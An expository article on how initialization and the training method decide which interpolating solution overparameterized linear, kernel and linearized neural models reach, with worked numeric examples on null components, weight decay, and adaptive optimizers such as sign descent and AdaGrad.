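# How initialization fixes what the data leave undetermined in overparameterized linear and kernel models, and how far this holds in networks that learn features

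## Background: models with more parameters than training data

An overparameterized model is a machine-learning model with more parameters than training examples. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to make the model's outputs match known answers. In such a model, many different settings of the weights can match every answer exactly and still give different outputs on inputs outside the training set. The model's behavior on new inputs then depends on which setting a training run reaches.

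Statisticians long distrusted models that fit their training data exactly. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, quotes a popular textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", meaning that it will predict poorly on unseen data. Large neural networks cast doubt on this warning because they often fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict well. According to Belkin, the best-fitting model is typically unique in the classical setting. Overparameterized models instead have a whole surface of perfect fits, only some of which generalize.

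### Linear models, squared loss and gradient descent

A linear model turns each input x into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x), and predicts with a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_pφ_p(x) = w·φ(x)

Here p is the number of weights and n is the number of training examples. The squared loss is the sum of the squared differences between predictions and targets over the training examples. It is zero exactly when every prediction equals its target.

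Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. For a linear model with squared loss, there is usually a single lowest point if the model has fewer weights than examples. When it has more weights than examples, the lowest points form a flat region, and gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to a point in that region.

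In a linear model, each training example gives one linear equation in the weights, so n examples give n equations in p unknowns. If p exceeds n and no example's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have infinitely many solutions, whatever the targets are. Each is called an interpolating solution because it fits every training example exactly. In a nonlinear model, having more weights than examples does not guarantee that such a solution exists. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, point out that a model may have many weights but an output that depends on only a few of them, in which case a perfect fit may not exist.

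### A picture with one example and two weights

Suppose we want to work out the prices of bread and honey from a single receipt for two loaves and one jar, which cost 10 in total. The feature vector is (2, 1), the target is 10, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are the unknown prices of a loaf and a jar. Every pair of prices with 2w₁ + w₂ = 10 fits the receipt, including (5, 0), (4, 2) and (3, 4). These interpolating solutions form a straight line when plotted with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis.

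The data span is the set of all weighted sums of the training examples' feature vectors. With a single receipt, it is the line through the origin and (2, 1). The null space is the set of weight directions at right angles to the data span, here the line through the origin and (−1, 2). In a linear model, moving the weights along the null space changes no training prediction. For example, lowering the bread price by 1 and raising the honey price by 2 leaves the receipt's total at 10. The line of interpolating solutions is therefore parallel to the null space.

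Orthogonal projection splits any weight vector into a part in the data span and a part in the null space, called the null component. The point (3, 4) projects onto the data span at (4, 2), leaving a null component of (−1, 2). The point (5, 0) also projects to (4, 2), leaving a null component of (1, −2). All solutions have the same projection, because the receipt fixes that part, so they differ only in their null components. The projection (4, 2) is itself a solution, and it is the minimum-norm solution, where the norm of a vector is its ordinary length.

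A new order of four loaves and two jars costs 20 under every solution, because it is the receipt doubled. But a single jar of honey costs 2 under (4, 2), 4 under (3, 4) and 0 under (5, 0). Its feature vector, (0, 1), is an off-span input, meaning that it lies partly outside the data span, so its predicted price depends on the null component.

The same split holds in any number of dimensions. With 1,000 weights and 100 linearly independent examples, the data span has 100 dimensions and the null space has 900. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) show that when a model has more weights than the n training inputs and m test inputs combined, and the feature vectors are linearly independent, some setting of the weights fits every training target and also produces any m predictions we choose on the test inputs, even random ones. They note that nobody would train a model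 this way, but a perfect fit to the training set does not, on its own, rule such a model out.

### Nonlinear features and kernels

"Linear" here means linear in the weights, so everything so far also applies when the prediction is not a straight-line function of the input. The features may be squares, products, sine waves or bumps centered on chosen points, as long as they stay fixed while training adjusts the weights that multiply them.

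A kernel is the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors, k(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z), and serves as a measure of their similarity. For single numbers u and v, Hardt and Recht give the example k(u, v) = (1 + uv)², the inner product of (1, √2u, u²) and (1, √2v, v²). The formula gives this inner product without computing the feature vectors. Other kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel, correspond to infinitely many features, so a model built on them always has more weights than examples.

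If the weights lie in the data span, the prediction at any input x is a weighted sum of its kernel similarities to the training inputs, α₁k(x₁, x) + … + α_nk(x_n, x), so n coefficients describe the whole function. A null component adds a term that is zero at every training input but can be nonzero elsewhere.

The choice of features, made before training begins, also affects which solution is shortest, because length depends on units. If honey is counted in half jars, the receipt's feature vector becomes (2, 2). In the shortest solution, a loaf now costs 2.5 and a full jar costs 5, instead of 4 and 2. Both price lists fit the receipt in either unit, but changing the unit changes which one is shortest. Hardt and Recht make the same point about kernels that share a set of features but scale them differently, where the scaling governs how readily each feature enters a minimum-norm fit.

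### Linearizing a neural network

A neural network passes its input through several layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then usually applies a fixed nonlinear function. Because each layer's weights multiply the outputs of the layer before, the network's output is not linear in its weights, and the picture of a flat valley floor no longer applies without modification.

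It applies again to a linearized network. Write w₀ for the initial weights and f₀ for the initial function, the input-output function that the network computes before any training. For weights w close to w₀, calculus gives the approximation

f_lin(x; w) = f₀(x) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

where ∇f(x; w₀) is the gradient of the output at x with respect to all the weights: a list of how fast the output changes as each weight changes. These gradients are the tangent features of x. The formula describes a linear model with tangent features in place of φ(x), plus the fixed function f₀. The inner product of the tangent features at two inputs is the tangent kernel, which the literature usually calls the neural tangent kernel or NTK.

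In the linearized network, the data span consists of all weighted sums of the training examples' tangent features. The minimum-norm correction is the smallest change to the initial weights that makes this network fit the training data. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that plain gradient descent on the squared loss, with small steps, converges to this correction, so the trained function is f₀ plus a sum of tangent-kernel terms.

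The network f(x) = abx, whose two weights a and b multiply the input in turn, shows what the linearization leaves out. Its tangent features at x, (bx, ax), depend on the weights. If training starts at a = b = 1 and raises the output at x = 1 from 1 to 4, both weights double, and the tangent kernel of that input with itself, a² + b², grows from 2 to 8. If training starts at a = b = 10 and raises the output by the same amount, from 100 to 103, each weight grows by about 1.5 percent and the kernel grows from 200 to 206. A linearization would therefore be accurate for the second run but not the first.

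### Lazy training and feature learning

Any smooth model stays close to its linearization for the first few steps of training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the model stays close to its linearization until training stops. In this regime the tangent kernel hardly changes, and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. Lazy networks can still learn a good deal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a very wide lazy network the weights and internal activations barely change, but the many small changes add up to a large change in the output.

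Feature learning is training in which the tangent features change substantially, though researchers do not agree on one definition. The criterion in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) is that the tangent kernel evolves during training. Simon and colleagues report that everyone accepts at least one requirement, which is that the hidden layers' activations on a given input must move away from their initial values. The two criteria overlap because, in a network with a linear output layer, the last hidden layer's activations are the tangent features for the output weights.

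Scale largely determines which regime a network is in. The product model above became nearly linear when its weights started large, and initialization scale, the typical size of the random weights at the start of training, has a similar effect in many larger networks. Chizat and colleagues prove more generally that if a model's initial output is zero, multiplying its output by a large enough constant makes training lazy for almost any smooth model. Width matters through the same mechanism. According to Simon and colleagues, the conventional scaling of weights, by one over the square root of the width, leads to lazy training as the width grows without limit. Scaling the final layer by one over the width instead allows feature learning.

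*Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* (2024) states that nobody fully understands where the lazy regime ends. It lists conditions for laziness that include far more neurons than data points, large initial weights and a small learning rate. Requiring far more neurons than data points seems too strong as a general rule, since the rescaling argument of Chizat and colleagues also covers models with too few parameters to fit their data. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, judge that networks in practical use often operate far from the lazy limit. But Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models behave nearly linearly during fine-tuning, in which an already trained model is trained further on a narrower task.

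### What decides between solutions

Two interpolating solutions have the same loss and the same prediction on every training example, so the training data alone cannot explain why a run ends at one and not the other, as Belkin observes. Something else must determine which solution the run reaches, and therefore how the model behaves on inputs unlike the training data.

One candidate is the starting weights. In least squares, gradient descent doesn't change the null component of the weights. In the receipt example, a run from prices (0, 0) ends at (4, 2), and a run from (1, 3) ends at (3, 4). Each endpoint is the solution nearest its starting point. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) concludes that varying the starting weights alone can produce every interpolating linear model. The distance between the trained weights and the minimum-norm solution equals the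 length of the initial null component. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) infer from this in *Neural Network Approximation* that proper initialization is important.

The other candidate is the training process, which includes the loss, the optimizer, the step size, the noise from sampling examples at random, any penalty on large weights, and when training stops. Researchers call it implicit regularization when this process steers a model toward a particular kind of solution even though no term in the loss favors it. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this steering as the reason neural networks generalize even without explicit penalties. Lavie and colleagues describe the usual view, that stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of examples) tends toward "simpler" solutions, as a hypothesis.

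The starting weights and the training process can both help determine what the data leave open. Even in least squares, the starting weights matter only because gradient descent leaves part of them unchanged. But the two explanations predict different results when a model is trained twice on the same data from different starting weights. The runs' initial disagreement on inputs outside the span of the training data should persist if the starting weights determine the predictions there, and shrink as training goes on if the process does.

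DeVore and colleagues caution that the linear argument does not carry over directly to neural networks, whose possible outputs do not form a linear space. The product model f(x) = abx shows one way it can fail. Training starts at a = 2 and b = 1, with a single example at x = 1 and a target of 10. The tangent features are (1, 2), so the null space is the line along (2, −1). One gradient step on half the squared error, with step size 1/16, takes the weights to (2.5, 2), where the tangent features are (2, 2.5). Because these no longer point along (1, 2), the next step moves the weights partly along the original null direction, (2, −1).

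## Why gradient descent leaves part of the weights unchanged in least squares

The features of a linear model never change during training, unlike the tangent features of the product model, so we can work out exactly where gradient descent ends from any starting weights.

To keep the formulas short, let x now stand for an input's feature vector, so that the model predicts w·x. The matrix X has the training vectors x₁, …, x_n as its rows, and y lists their targets. Then Xw lists the predictions on the training set, and the loss is L(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖², half the sum of the squared errors. (The half only cancels a factor of 2 in the gradient.)

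### Every update lies in the data span

The gradient of this loss is

∇L(w) = (w·x₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + (w·x_n − y_n)x_n = Xᵀ(Xw − y)

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. Each example contributes its own feature vector, multiplied by the model's current error on that example. The gradient is therefore a weighted sum of training vectors, which puts it in the data span, and the sum of any number of updates lies there too. A null direction is at right angles to all of them, so the null component of the weights keeps its initial value throughout training.

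This argument doesn't depend on the step size, the number of steps or whether training converges. It also covers stochastic gradient descent, because a step on one example changes the weights by a multiple of that example's vector, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. DeVore and colleagues, in *Neural Network Approximation*, reach the same conclusion from the loss, which is flat along every null direction, so its gradient has no component there. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the null space a "frozen subspace".

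### The weights after k steps, and their limit

The part of the weights inside the data span does move. Write r_k = y − Xw_k for the residual after k steps, meaning the targets minus the current predictions. A step of size η adds ηXᵀr_k to the weights, which adds ηXXᵀr_k to the predictions. The residual therefore follows the rule

r_{k+1} = (I − ηXXᵀ)r_k

where I is the identity matrix. If the training vectors are linearly independent, XXᵀ has an inverse, and adding up the first k updates as a geometric series gives

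w_k = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹[I − (I − ηXXᵀ)^k](y − Xw₀)

Shah, Kyrillidis and Sanghavi (2019) derive this formula in *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* for weights initialized at zero, in which case the last factor reduces to y.

Whether the residual vanishes depends on the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − ηλ, and repeated multiplication shrinks it to zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. Gradient descent therefore converges for any start and any targets exactly when

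0 < η < 2/λ_max

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, use the stricter condition η ≤ 1/λ_max. It is sufficient but not necessary, and it has the side benefit that the predictions never overshoot along any eigenvector. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, sets the speed, because the slowest part of the residual takes on the order of 1/(ηλ_min) steps to fade.

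As k grows, the square bracket in the formula for w_k approaches I. What remains is the pseudoinverse, X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, which converts a list of targets into the shortest weight vector that produces them. The limit has two equivalent forms:

w_final = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀)

w_final = (I − X⁺X)w₀ + X⁺y

The matrix X⁺X projects onto the data span, so (I − X⁺X)w₀ is the null component of w₀. The trained weights are this null component plus the minimum-norm solution. Equivalently, in the form with y − Xw₀, they are the initial weights plus a correction. The correction fits the initial residual y − f₀(X), where f₀(X) lists the initial predictions on the training set, rather than y, because its predictions are added to the initial ones.

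### A worked example with one training input

With a single training input x = (3, 4), target y = 10 and starting weights w₀ = (1, 0), the initial prediction is 3 and the residual is 7. Here XXᵀ is the number 3² + 4² = 25, so the step size η has to be below 2/25 = 0.08 for gradient descent to converge. With η = 0.02, every step halves the residual, because 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5.

| Steps | Weights | Prediction at (3, 4) | Prediction at (4, −3) |
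|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | (1.42, 0.56) | 6.5 | 4 |
| 2 | (1.63, 0.84) | 8.25 | 4 |
| 3 | (1.735, 0.98) | 9.125 | 4 |
| Limit | (1.84, 1.12) | 10 | 4 |

The test input (4, −3) is orthogonal to the training input, since 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0, so its prediction stays at 4 throughout training. This holds even when η is too large for training to converge. With η = 0.1, the residual goes from 7 to −10.5 to 15.75 and keeps growing in magnitude, but the weights still move only back and forth along the direction (3, 4).

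Gradient descent started from zero would end at (1.2, 1.6) instead of (1.84, 1.12). The difference, (0.64, −0.48), is the null component of the starting vector (1, 0). The rest of that vector, (0.36, 0.48), lies in the data span, and training overwrites it.

The correction from (1, 0) is (0.84, 1.12), which is 7/25 of the training input, because the initial prediction of 3 is 7 below the target of 10. If we instead added the full fit to the target, (1.2, 1.6), the weights would be (2.2, 1.6) and the prediction would be 13, because the initial 3 would be counted twice.

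### Gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its start

Let v be any interpolating solution other than w_final. Both make the same predictions on the training set, so v − w_final lies in the null space. The total movement w_final − w₀ is a sum of updates, so it lies in the data span. These two vectors are at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖v − w₀‖² = ‖v − w_final‖² + ‖w_final − w₀‖²

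Since v differs from w_final, the term ‖v − w_final‖² is positive, so v is farther from the start than w_final is. In the example, the weights (2, 1) also fit the training input. Their squared distance from the start, (1, 0), is 2, compared with 1.96 for w_final. The difference, 0.04, is the squared distance between the two solutions.

The weights move a distance equal to the length of X⁺(y − Xw₀), which is 1.4 here. Oymak, in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Optimization with Applications to Neural Nets*, gives this distance as the length of X⁺y, which would be 2. That formula is correct when the initial weights have no component in the span of the data, for example when they are zero, but not in general.

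Gradient descent finds the solution closest to its starting point, so from zero it finds the shortest, or minimum-norm, solution. Belkin notes that any other start in the data span leads to the same solution. For instance, weights of (6, 8) initially predict 50 for a target of 10, but training brings them to (1.2, 1.6), just as it does from zero. Dodd and Harrison (2002), in *Steepest Decsent for Generalised and Regularised Solution of Linear Operator Equations*, state that the method reaches the minimum-norm solution if and only if the start lies in the data span.

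### Where the result comes from

The result is older than its use in machine learning. Numerical analysts call gradient descent on least squares with a fixed step size the Landweber iteration, after Louis Landweber's 1951 paper. Kammerer and Nashed (1971), in *Iterative Methods for Best Approximate Solutions of Linear Integral Equations*, proved the formula for the limit from any starting point, under the step-size condition given above. In the integral equations they studied, the unknown is a function, and convergence can require conditions that a finite training set always meets. Their result also covers equations with no exact solution, as when two identical inputs have different targets. The iteration then converges to a least-squares solution that keeps the null component of the starting point.

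Kammerer and Nashed credit H. Bialy with a 1959 theorem of the same form for a narrower class of equations, and Votruba with a matching result about Cimmino's 1938 iterative method for matrices. They also obtain the same kind of limit for steepest descent, which chooses the best step size at each step.

Machine-learning researchers took up the result to understand why models with more weights than data points still predict well, and several treated only the case where the weights start at zero. Zhang and colleagues derive this case in a few lines without computing a limit. Starting from zero, the weights always have the form w = Xᵀα, where α is a list of n coefficients. If they also fit the data, then XXᵀα = y, which has exactly one solution. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2018) fills in the details, including the Pythagorean proof that the resulting w is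 the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi allow any starting weights and look for the "closest to initialization" property in nonlinear models.

### What the data fix and what the initial weights fix

Any test input splits into a part in the data span and a part orthogonal to it, x = x_in + x_out. The minimum-norm solution is orthogonal to x_out, and the null component of w₀ is orthogonal to x_in, so the trained model predicts

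w_final·x = (X⁺y)·x_in + w₀·x_out

The training data determine the prediction on x_in. If x_in is a weighted sum of the training inputs, its prediction is the same weighted sum of their targets. On x_out, the trained model still computes its initial function, so the prediction there depends only on the initial weights. In the example, the input (7, 1) is (3, 4) + (4, −3), and the trained model predicts 10 + 4 = 14. If it had started from zero weights, it would predict 10.

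Suppose the targets come, without noise, from some true weights w*. The trained model is then right on x_in, so its error at x is (w₀ − w*)·x_out. The closer the start's null component is to that of w*, the better the start. If the true weights in the example are (2, 1), the correct output at (4, −3) is 5, and the start at (1, 0), which predicts 4, is better than the start at zero, which predicts 0. If the true weights are (0.4, 2.2), the correct output is −5 and the start at zero is better. Both weight vectors produce the target 10 at (3, 4), so we can't use the training data to choose between the starts.

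### Random initial weights add variance

Suppose the entries of w₀ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². Before training, the prediction w₀·x has variance σ²‖x‖² across random starts. Training replaces the part of the prediction that comes from x_in and keeps the part that comes from x_out, so the initial weights leave a variance of

σ²‖x_out‖²

Training cuts the variance from 50σ² to 25σ² at (7, 1) and leaves it at 25σ² at (4, −3). At the training input, (3, 4), the variance falls from 25σ² to zero because every run makes the same prediction there, whatever its initial weights.

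With many more weights than examples, most of a typical new input can lie outside the data span. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the average share of ‖x‖² outside the span is 1 − n/p, or 90 percent for 100 examples and 1,000 weights. Advani and Saxe work out the consequence for test error. In their setup, a linear "teacher" with random weights of variance σ_w² generates the targets, and a linear "student" with initial weights of variance σ² learns from them. The inputs have an average squared length of 1. After long training with n < p, the null directions contribute

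(1 − n/p)(σ_w² + σ²)

to the expected squared error on a new input. The term with σ_w² is the price of never having seen those directions. The term with σ² comes from the random start alone, and it doubles this part of the error if the student's initial weights are as large as the teacher's. With more examples than weights, the null space normally disappears, and the influence of the start fades completely if training runs long enough.

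Advani and Saxe conclude that small initial weights are critical when data are scarce relative to the size of the model. Their calculation supports this for initial weights that carry no information about the task. They draw the teacher's weights from a distribution centered on zero, independently of the student's initial weights, so their setup makes zero the best available guess. Initial weights already close to the teacher's would do better than zero.

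### When the shortest solution is a poor guess

Starting at zero removes the random variance but amounts to guessing that the true weights have no null component. To show when this guess works well, Hardt and Recht add the training examples one at a time. Suppose the current shortest solution makes an error of e on the next example, and s is the distance from that example's feature vector to the span of the earlier ones. The smallest correction that preserves the earlier fits adds a multiple of the part of the new vector orthogonal to that span. This correction is orthogonal to the current weights and has length |e|/s, so the squared length of the solution grows by e²/s².

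No s exceeds R, the length of the longest input, so the squared errors on successive new examples add up to at most R² times the squared length of the final solution. If some weight vector of length B fits all the data, the average squared error on the next example is therefore at most R²B²/n. Hardt and Recht use this kind of argument to prove a bound nearly identical to the one for the Perceptron, a classic algorithm for training linear classifiers. The guess is therefore good when a short weight vector fits the data and there are enough examples, but the bound guarantees little when the true rule needs a long vector.

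Noise can also make the shortest solution inaccurate. Take the training inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) with targets 1 and 1.1, for which the shortest solution is (1, 1, 0). If noise raises the second target to 1.2, the shortest solution becomes (1, 2, 0), so an error of 0.1 in one target moves a weight by 1. This happens because the two inputs are nearly parallel, which gives XXᵀ a very small eigenvalue. Such eigenvalues are common when the number of weights is close to the number of examples. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* finds a high prediction error for minimum-norm fits with only slightly more weights than examples, and a lower one for fits with many more. Changing the starting weights doesn't help, because the error lies inside the data span. Stopping early does help, because gradient descent learns the noisy directions most slowly. In the teacher-student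 setup, Advani and Saxe find that stopping at the best time gives an error within about 3 percent of that of the best possible method, if the initial weights are small.

Length is also a poor guide for choosing between sets of features, though comparing lengths makes more sense when solutions use the same features. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST collection of handwritten digits exactly with a minimum-norm solution of length about 220, which had a test error of 1.2 percent. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the length rose to 390 but the test error fell by half. Advani and Saxe suggest that longer weights are justified if the new features reveal more of the signal, because there is then a stronger rule to learn.

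An example from Shah and colleagues shows that, even with fixed features, the shortest solution can be the wrong one. The example has 10 training examples and 60 weights, and the target is either 1/32 or −1/32. The first feature equals the target, and the second and third are always 1. Each training example also has private features, one if its target is positive and five if it is negative, which equal 1 for that example and 0 for all others. The weight vector (1, 0, …, 0) has length 1 and is right on every possible input. But a vector less than 0.1 long can memorize the training set by putting a weight of 1/32 on each positive example's private feature and −1/160 on each of a negative example's five.

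The shortest solution can't be longer than the memorizing one, so its weight on the informative first feature is below 0.1. The weights on the private features don't help classify new inputs, because new inputs don't share those features. In the experiment, gradient descent from zero classified 63 percent of new inputs correctly, while a variant of the adaptive optimizer AdaGrad, which also fits the training data but ends at a different solution, classified all of them correctly.

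The outcome depends on the units of the first feature, as in the receipt example. If we multiply that feature by 32, the correct solution shrinks to a length of 1/32. Except for the overall scale of the targets, the rescaled problem is the one Wilson and colleagues posed in 2017 to show the opposite. Shah and colleagues report that on this problem gradient descent classifies every new input correctly as long as the training set has more than one positive example for every three negative ones, while AdaGrad gets only the positive class right.

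## How the loss, the optimizer, weight decay and noise alter the result

AdaGrad and gradient descent can start from the same weights and fit the same data exactly, yet end at different solutions. The null component therefore depends on the training method as well as the starting weights. In a linear model, we can find the effect of most training choices by checking whether the updates stay in the span of the data.

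Most of the calculations below reuse the training input (3, 4) with target 10 and the starting weights (1, 0). Gradient descent ends at (1.84, 1.12), and its prediction at the orthogonal input (4, −3) stays at 4. Any other method that changes that prediction has changed the null component.

### Choices that leave the null component alone

If a differentiable loss depends on the weights only through the training predictions, its gradient is

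∇L(w) = c₁x₁ + … + c_nx_n

where c_i is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction on example i. Another loss gives other coefficients but the same vectors, so the gradient stays in the data span. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, conclude that gradient descent reaches the same solution for every loss that is smallest at exactly one finite prediction, as long as training reaches a perfect fit. The Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, is one of these. It changes the speed of training in the example, but the run still ends at (1.84, 1.12).

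A learning-rate schedule multiplies the gradient by a different number at each step, which doesn't change its direction. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, and normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by roughly its own length. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi, 2026) proves that both methods converge to the gradient descent solution if the steps are small enough, even with mini-batches.

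Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one:

w_{k+1} = w_k + β(w_k − w_{k−1}) − η∇L(w_k)

With momentum, each new step lies in the data span because the previous step does. Gunasekar and colleagues state this for weights that start at zero, but the argument holds for any starting weights if the initial momentum is zero. Averaging the weights over several steps also leaves the null component unchanged, because it is the same at every step.

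Mini-batches preserve the null component for the same reason as the full gradient does. Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, show in a different way that single-example steps lead to the closest solution. Let w be any interpolating solution, and let e be the current error on the example x used in the next step. That step reduces the squared distance to w by

η(2 − η‖x‖²)e²

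This amount doesn't depend on w, so each step reduces the squared distance to every interpolating solution equally, and their order by distance never changes. The solution the run reaches must therefore have been the closest one at the start. In the example, the first step with η = 0.02 lowers the squared distance to (1.84, 1.12) from 1.96 to 0.49, and the squared distance to (2, 1) from 2 to 0.53. The argument holds only if η is below 2/‖x‖² for every training example and a perfect fit exists. Without a perfect fit, some example always has an error, and a constant step size keeps the weights moving.

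### Logistic loss: a constant part of a growing vector

Classifiers often train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the prediction times the label, +1 or −1. This loss falls as m grows but never reaches zero. If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after t steps the weights are

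w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. Since ŵ is a weighted sum of training vectors, unbounded growth occurs only in the data span. The component of the initialization orthogonal to that span remains in ρ(t), unchanged.

Soudry and colleagues describe the outcome as independent of the starting point, which is true of the weights' direction in the limit. They also show that the direction converges very slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/log t. Suppose the example (3, 4) has the label +1 and training starts at (1, 0). The null component, (0.64, −0.48), is then 80 percent as long as the whole weight vector. With very small steps, this share falls to 37 percent after a training time of 1,000 (the number of steps times the step size) and is still 23 percent after 1 million.

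The output at (4, −3) stays at 4 throughout, so the classifier puts this input in the positive class only because of its initial weights. Inputs that lie only partly outside the data span can also keep their initial class for a long time. The input (3.7, −3.4) is (4, −3) minus a tenth of (3, 4), and its output is 4 − 0.1m, where m is the margin at (3, 4). The vector ŵ puts this input in the negative class, but the trained model does so only once m exceeds 40, at a training time of about 10¹⁶.

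### Weight decay removes the initial function where there are no data

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If λ now stands for its strength, instead of an eigenvalue, the update is

w_{k+1} = (1 − ηλ)w_k − η∇L(w_k)

The gradient still lies in the data span, so each step multiplies the null component by 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.0001, 10,000 steps multiply it by 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. The prediction at (4, −3) falls from 4 to about 1.47 after 10,000 steps and to about 0.03 after 50,000.

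In the data span, the gradient counteracts the shrinkage. With η = 0.02, the prediction at (3, 4) settles at 9.998 instead of 10. Weak weight decay therefore barely affects the fit, but over a long training run it brings the weights close to the minimum-norm solution, whatever the initialization.

Removing the initial weights' component outside the data span helps if those weights are random. *Minnorm training* (2018) tested an algorithm that minimizes the norm of the weights, using deep linear networks with too little data to determine them. The algorithm's final test error was the same for every initialization scale, while the error of ordinary gradient descent grew with the scale. But if the initial weights come from useful earlier training, decay toward zero discards what they contribute outside the data span. Penalizing the distance from the initial weights, with ½λ‖w − w₀‖², avoids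 this. The penalty's gradient, λ(w − w₀), has no component outside the data span as long as w and w₀ have the same component there.

Developers of large language models mostly use AdamW, which combines the optimizer Adam with weight decay. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, write the current weights as a weighted combination of the initial weights and all later updates. The coefficient of the initial weights is the product of 1 − ηλ over all steps, where η is the learning rate, which may change during training, and λ is the weight decay coefficient. They give 0.1 as the typical value of λ for language models. At an average learning rate of 0.0003, the coefficient of the initial weights would fall from 1 to about 0.37 in about 33,000 steps. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) obtains the same exponential decay from a simplified quadratic model of the training loss.

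Bergsma and colleagues note that this way of counting leaves out the indirect effect that earlier weights have by changing later updates. The null component of a linear model has no such effect, because the gradients depend on the weights only through the training predictions, which the null component doesn't change.

### Optimizers that rescale each weight separately

Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp divide each entry of the gradient by a measure of its past size. The divisors differ between entries, so the update usually leaves the data span. The simplest limit of Adam is sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every weight by the same amount.

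At the start (1, 0), the gradient is −7 × (3, 4) = (−21, −28), so sign descent raises both weights equally. Each step of 0.1 raises the prediction at (3, 4) by 0.7. After ten steps, the weights are (2, 1) and the prediction there is exactly 10. The prediction at (4, −3) has risen from 4 to 5.

Gradient descent raises the two weights by 0.84 and 1.12, while sign descent raises each by 1 and reaches (2, 1). Of all the solutions, this one has the smallest maximum change in any single weight. Sign descent doesn't find such a solution in every problem. Gunasekar and colleagues studied steepest descent, a family of methods that measure step length in different norms, and found that such a method doesn't always end at the solution closest to the start in its own norm.

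The calculation also covers the full adaptive methods AdaGrad, Adam and RMSProp. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the weights start at zero and some multiple of sign(Xᵀy) fits the data, all three methods converge to that multiple. If we apply this result to the change in the weights, with the residual 7 in place of the target, all three end the example at (2, 1). The proof leaves out the small constant that practical versions add to the divisors.

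These optimizers keep the initial null component and add a shift to it. A run from (−3, 3) starts with the same prediction at (3, 4) as the run from (1, 0), namely 3, so it has the same gradients and makes the same updates. Sign descent takes it to (−2, 4), which raises its prediction at (4, −3) from −21 to −20. The two runs' predictions at that input differ by 25 both before and after training. Any method that computes its updates from the gradients alone preserves the gap between two runs whose starts differ only in their null components. If the starts also differ in the data span, the shifts can differ too.

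The size of the shift can depend on the step size. Ghane and colleagues study an update that divides each gradient entry g by ε + |g|, as Adam would without momentum or a running average. This update resembles sign descent while the gradients are large and gradient descent once they are small. In their experiments with two weights and with 200, changing the step size changed the final solution.

They also work out a related method exactly, with the training input (1, 2), target 0 and start (1, 1). Gradient descent ends at (0.4, −0.2). The other method adds to each gradient a copy whose entries are 1 closer to zero, or zero if they were already within 1 of it. For step sizes η between 5/54 and 7/54, it ends at

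(0.4 + 0.4η, −0.2 − 0.2η)

With η = 0.1, the output at the orthogonal input (2, −1) rises only from its initial value of 1 to 1.1. Ghane and colleagues prove that the shift is small whenever the starting weights are close to the gradient descent solution. They suggest that changing the optimizer may make little difference when fine-tuning starts this close.

The step size doesn't matter if the divisors stay fixed. Let P be a fixed matrix with positive eigenvalues that multiplies every gradient. Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization*, give the limit as

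w_final = w₀ + PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀)

If P is the identity, this is the gradient descent formula. If P is diagonal with entries 1/3 and 1/4, the formula gives (2, 1) in the example. A diagonal P amounts to changing the units of the features, like counting honey in half jars.

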